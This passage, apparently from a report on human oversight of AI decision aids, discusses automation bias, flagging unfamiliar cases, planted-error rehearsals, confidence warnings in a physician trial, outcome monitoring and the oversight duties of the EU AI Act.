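The software flags 575 cases, of which 80, or about one in seven, are novel. It misses another 20 novel cases. If each check takes ten minutes, the 575 checks take about 96 hours, or 72 minutes for each novel case found. Raising the threshold so that only 1% of familiar cases cause a false alarm would save 396 checks, but the software would probably miss more novel cases.

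The AI system may also get a novel case right. Suppose it errs on 1% of familiar cases and 30% of novel ones, and that flagged familiar cases are no harder than other familiar cases. It then makes 129 errors, about 29 in flagged cases and 100 in unflagged ones. Even if staff corrected every error in the flagged cases, more than three quarters of all errors would remain. But 5% of the flagged cases contain an error, compared with about 1% of the others, so staff with limited time for checking would find nearly five times as many errors per check among the flagged cases.

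The number of flags is useful too. If the share of novel cases rose from 1% to 10%, the software would flag 1,250 cases in 10,000 instead of 575, and a manager could notice the increase before anyone knew the correct answer to any of the cases.

This method cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same, as when Covid-19 patients have the same readings as earlier patients with bacterial sepsis. It also depends on what is measured, so a refrigerated container may look like any other if the measurements don't include machinery.

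Operators may not respond sensibly when a case is flagged as unfamiliar. Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a model more for unfamiliar cases. An organisation should therefore decide in advance what a flag triggers, such as opening the container or asking a second radiologist, instead of leaving each operator to decide how much to discount the advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

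An operator who has to judge an unfamiliar case herself could do so before seeing the system's answer, so that it doesn't influence her. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues tested this measure and two similar ones, making people wait for the AI's recommendation and letting them choose whether to see it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best.

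Ashktorab and colleagues then tested similar measures on writing. Thirty-four people each completed eight tasks editing a language model's answers to questions about a company's staff policies. Some answers contained invented information. Depending on the version, participants had to highlight text, write their own answer or read first. These steps improved the final answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented information. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the model's answer to it, even when the two conflicted. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

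The radiologists in Pesapane's experiment also often gave up correct answers they had already recorded, so judging first does not reliably stop people from adopting bad advice. It is still useful because it shows the organisation how often the operator and the system disagree.

Suppose the operator answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the system answers 95% correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 23% of cases (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95%). If a new kind of case lowers the system's accuracy to 60% and the operator's stays the same, they disagree in 44%. In 50 such cases, an organisation would expect 22 disagreements instead of 11 or 12, an increase that is unlikely to happen by chance. The organisation could notice the increase long before it learned the right answers.

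However, the figure does not show who has become less accurate. If the system stayed at 95% and the operator fell to 60%, they would disagree in 41% of cases. Someone would have to investigate the disagreements to find out. They might also disagree less often than before if the operator and the system started making the same mistakes.

The main drawback is that a radiologist who reads every scan alone before looking at the software's marks saves no reading time. A hospital could ask for independent readings of all flagged scans and a random sample of the rest. It should have someone else review cases where the radiologist and the software disagree, because the radiologist may otherwise adopt the software's answer as soon as she sees it.

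### Rehearsing with planted errors

An organisation also needs to know how many of a system's errors its operators would notice. It can plant errors in the system's output and count how many they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents. The result also helps to correct the track record. If operators catch a share s of the planted errors and report k real ones, then

estimated number of real errors = k / s

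For example, suppose inspectors report 12 real errors in 5,000 cases and catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. The program has probably made about 20 errors, so its error rate is about 0.4% rather than the recorded 0.24%. With only 20 planted errors, the true share that inspectors catch could be from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real errors between about 15 and 33. With 200 planted errors and the same 60%, the range would be about 18 to 23. Neither range accounts for chance variation in the number of real errors reported.

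This correction assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones. That is more likely to be true if the organisation reuses errors that the system made elsewhere.

A good rehearsal should include unusual cases in which the system is right. Otherwise, operators may learn to reject the system's advice whenever something looks odd, which can be a mistake. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, would have done better to believe the altitude readings. Operators should also find out soon afterwards what they missed, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did between rounds.

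Rehearsals take staff time, and an organisation must make sure no planted error reaches a patient or releases a container. Using old cases in a separate training session avoids this danger, but everyone then knows it is a test. Some such training begins before people enter a profession. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a web application with an AI chatbot.

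### Warnings about particular answers

Even an operator who has practised finding errors cannot check every answer equally closely. In a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether warnings could direct physicians' attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Several of them had worked on the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

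In the new trial, 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The trial's registration required at least ten hours of training in using language models. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. A randomly chosen group first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. With each recommendation, this group also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Red meant low confidence, according to the registration on DecenTrialz. The control group saw only the recommendations.

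Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. If the warnings helped only in the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points compared with good advice, so the warnings may have recovered about half of such a loss. That comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

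Some of the gain may also have come from the other three cases, if green lights encouraged physicians to accept correct advice. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure either. That figure, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, is a track record and is the same for every patient, whereas the traffic light was supposed to show whether to trust the answer for a particular patient.

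The traffic light may not work for a case that is unfamiliar to all of the models. Suppose each of the three rating models misses one error in five. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they always miss the same errors, the figure is 20%. For a disease that none of them has learned about, it could be close to 100%, and the physician would be worse off than with no light, because she would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

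The trial was a favourable test in this respect because the researchers planted the errors. A rating model that can produce the right diagnosis can detect a mistake that someone has inserted into another model's answer, but it is less likely to detect one that it would have made too. Models from different companies may share such mistakes because they are trained on much of the same published text.

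The models might also disagree about an unfamiliar case, which would be a useful warning, but an average can hide the disagreement. Ratings of 20, 30 and 85 have the same average as three ratings of 45, so someone who sees only the average can't tell whether the models disagree or are equally unsure. Displaying the individual ratings would take almost no effort. Researchers could test whether the warnings work in new situations by repeating the trial with diseases first described after the models' training ended and with errors that ChatGPT made on its own.

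A hospital could combine such ratings with software that flags unfamiliar inputs, because that software compares each patient with earlier ones and does not depend on any language model having information about the disease. A green light beside a flag would mean that the models' answers agreed about a patient unlike those in the hospital's record.

A system's explanation can also affect how well people spot its mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from images and a short description. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps radiologists can check each step of an argument for errors, which they can't do with a list. But explanations did not make the programmers Kaufman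 and Murali studied more accurate, so a hospital should test an explanation format before relying on it.

### Monitoring outcomes and testing again after changes

Outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether a system still works. As the Michigan sepsis alarm showed, a monitoring team can count alerts within days but must learn what happened to patients to know how many alerts were wrong. Gaube and colleagues assign this task to people who watch combined results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained.

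A team can set a rule for when to investigate. Suppose a program normally gets 1% of cases wrong, and the team checks the outcomes of 500 randomly chosen cases each month, expecting about five errors. If the team investigates whenever it finds ten or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate triples to 3%, the team will notice in about 93% of months. A smaller rise, to 1.5%, would trigger an investigation in only about 22% of months.

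The sample has to include cases in which the system recommended no action, even though opening containers marked "clear" delays lorries.

Some outcomes also arrive late. A cancer that a radiologist missed may take years to appear, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software. The AI Act (Osborne Clarke's copy) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. A hospital that kept its own logs for only six months could lose the evidence needed to connect a late diagnosis with the software's advice.

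After every update, the organisation should test the system again, for example on a stored set of old cases with known answers. If 30 of 2,000 answers have changed, experts can judge whether each of the 30 is better or worse. Language models may answer the same case differently each time, so testers have to run each case several times to separate an effect of the update from ordinary variation. The stored cases must also stay out of the training data, or the new version may have learned the answers.

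Rerunning a system on old cases shows whether the system has changed, but not whether the world has. A model that still gives every stored patient the same score may fail on patients with a new disease. The organisation therefore needs recent cases as well, which take more work because someone has to establish the right answers. To support an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for refrigerated containers, the port needs to check about 300 of them without finding an error. If five arrive each day, this takes two months, during which inspectors should open every refrigerated container.

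The organisation should also not wait for the supplier to announce a major change. The AI Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A routine update of a hospital's own records may affect the system without meeting this definition.

### What the law requires operators to understand

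The EU has weakened its general rule on AI knowledge. Article 4 of the AI Act had required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has instead required them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies, and did not suit every kind of organisation.

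Article 14 is more specific and applies only to high-risk systems. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can do so effectively. Those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, notice unexpected performance and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. In the terms used for the port inspector, Article 4 mainly concerns AI knowledge, while Article 14 also requires system familiarity.

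The 2026 regulation postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under the EU's product safety laws, such as some medical devices. The European Commission may limit the duty for such products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. A grace period also covers types of system lawfully on the market before these dates, as long as their design does not change significantly. The systems with the longest track records may therefore be the last to come under Article 14.

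The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover systems such as the Patriot or Maven. The nearest international equivalent is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, dates to 9 November 2023. Under it, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce automation bias. This would include both the analyst who works with the software and the officer who approves a list of targets.

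Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. MeriTalk described the version the United States published in February 2023 as guidelines that were not legally binding. The November text likewise sets out what states "should" do and contains no penalties.

### Can operators meet these duties?

These rules seem to depend on a competence that people did not show in the experiments. Flawed advice lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial, and people in the flight simulator missed many of the software's failures although they knew it could fail. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but perhaps because they were skilled at identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users"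 to make even obvious errors. If so, an organisation could train its staff and pass an inspection but still have operators who approve wrong answers.

A defender of the rules can reply that they require more than training. Article 14 mainly requires the provider to supply a system that people can oversee, with suitable interface tools. Article 26, which the 2026 regulation also left unchanged, requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them as needed. The military declaration also calls for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch it off. Kahn and colleagues similarly recommend changing design and procedures as well as training.

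The trial of traffic lights gives this reply some support. All of the physicians had training in AI, and those who also received warnings did better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people struggled to oversee an AI system without such help. Four groups of three psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks, but for that they needed to know where it was weak.

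Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which tiredness can undermine), and the motivation to do the job well. Training mostly addresses knowledge, while the other conditions depend on working hours, authority and how the organisation designs the job. The workshops recorded what participants experienced and wanted, but did not test whether a better interface helped them catch more errors.

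The rules are most specific about biometric identification. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), but the second person adds little if both mistake the same lookalikes for matches.

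The rules require more than training, but they do not require anyone to show that the arrangement works. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves much to the provider's judgement. A hospital could have clear instructions, trained staff and a stop button without knowing whether its doctors notice one wrong answer in ten or nine in ten. The hospital could plant errors to find out, but Article 14 does not require this.
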